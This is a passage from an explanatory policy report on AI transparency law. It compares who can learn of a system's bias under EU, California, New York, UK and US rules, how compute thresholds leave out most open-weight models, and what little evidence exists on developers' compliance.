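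### Who would learn of one bias

The differences are easier to see with a single fact. Suppose a developer's tests find that its system wrongly turns down 12 percent of qualified women and 6 percent of qualified men. The figure for women was 18 percent before the developer added more data about them. (All three numbers are invented, and for a hospital tool the error would be a missed illness.)

| Regime | Who must be able to learn of the bias | Who must be able to learn of the mitigation | Status |
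|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Regulators and usually customers; the public for many sensitive uses | Regulators | Starts December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU, general-purpose models | The AI Office, on request; perhaps downstream developers | The AI Office, on request | Commission can fine since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Nobody | Nobody | In force |
| California, AB 2013 | Nobody | The public, in part | In force; xAI's appeal pending |
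| New York, RAISE Act | Nobody | Nobody | Due to start January 2027 |
| US health record rule | Hospital staff | Hospital staff | Began January 2025; removal proposed |
| White House accord | Perhaps auditors | Perhaps auditors | Voluntary |

The public can read more about the risks that concern frontier companies than about the ordinary errors that affect individual people. One argument for this is that a catastrophe could hurt anyone, so everyone has an interest in the precautions, while a hospital can make better use of a table of error rates than the public can. But the women in the example have the strongest interest in the 12 percent figure, and only the EU's database might let them find it.

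Extending any of these regimes to require publication of the two error rates would take little extra work, because the developer has already measured them. A legislature could give developers the same right to redact real secrets that California gives frontier companies.

### Models below the thresholds

The laws on catastrophic and systemic risk decide which models they cover by how much computation was used to train them. The AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and California's threshold is 10<sup>26</sup>. Chae and colleagues object that these thresholds leave out most open-weight models.

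A rough calculation supports them. Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters and was first trained on about 5.5 trillion tokens, which took about 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. That is about a ninth of the EU's threshold and a ninetieth of California's, even though the model is far larger than most on Hugging Face.

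The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk even if it falls below the EU's threshold, and it can also change the threshold (European Commission, 2025). Its guidelines spare most people who modify existing models, so that the vast majority of developers can build on these models without excessive regulatory burden (European Commission, *General FAQ*).

Exempting hobbyists from documentation is sensible, but it shifts the work to whoever puts a small model to serious use. Suppose a bank downloads a free text classifier from Hugging Face and builds it into a credit-scoring system. From December 2027, the bank must write the technical file, including the risks of discrimination. Commercial suppliers must give the bank the information it needs under a written agreement, but the European Union exempts suppliers of free and open-source components other than general-purpose models.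 The bank would therefore have only the classifier's model card, which probably contains nothing substantive about risk. It would have to test the classifier itself or choose a better-documented one. If enough banks chose better-documented classifiers, developers would have a reason to write better cards.

### Whether developers comply

There is little evidence on compliance, because the most demanding duties have not yet taken effect and regulators keep most of the documents confidential. Compliance is easier to check when the law requires developers to publish. Hattingh, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have published the training-data summaries that AB 2013 requires. Outsiders can't check whether those summaries are complete.

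The UK requires central government departments to publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly affects decisions or deals directly with the public. The template has fields for risks, mitigations and the alternatives a department considered. Neither the AI Act nor most model cards cover alternatives. But Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found that departments had published only 33 records by January 2025, almost a year after the government made them compulsory. The register has grown since.

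New York City went further than any of the regimes in the table. Since 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish the results of an independent bias audit, with figures by sex and race. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18.

The other 373 may not have broken the law. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace a human decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An employer that decides its tool isn't covered publishes nothing, and outsiders can't tell this from a violation. EU regulators will face the same difficulty with developers who decide that their systems are not high-risk, although the regulators will be able to demand the written assessment.
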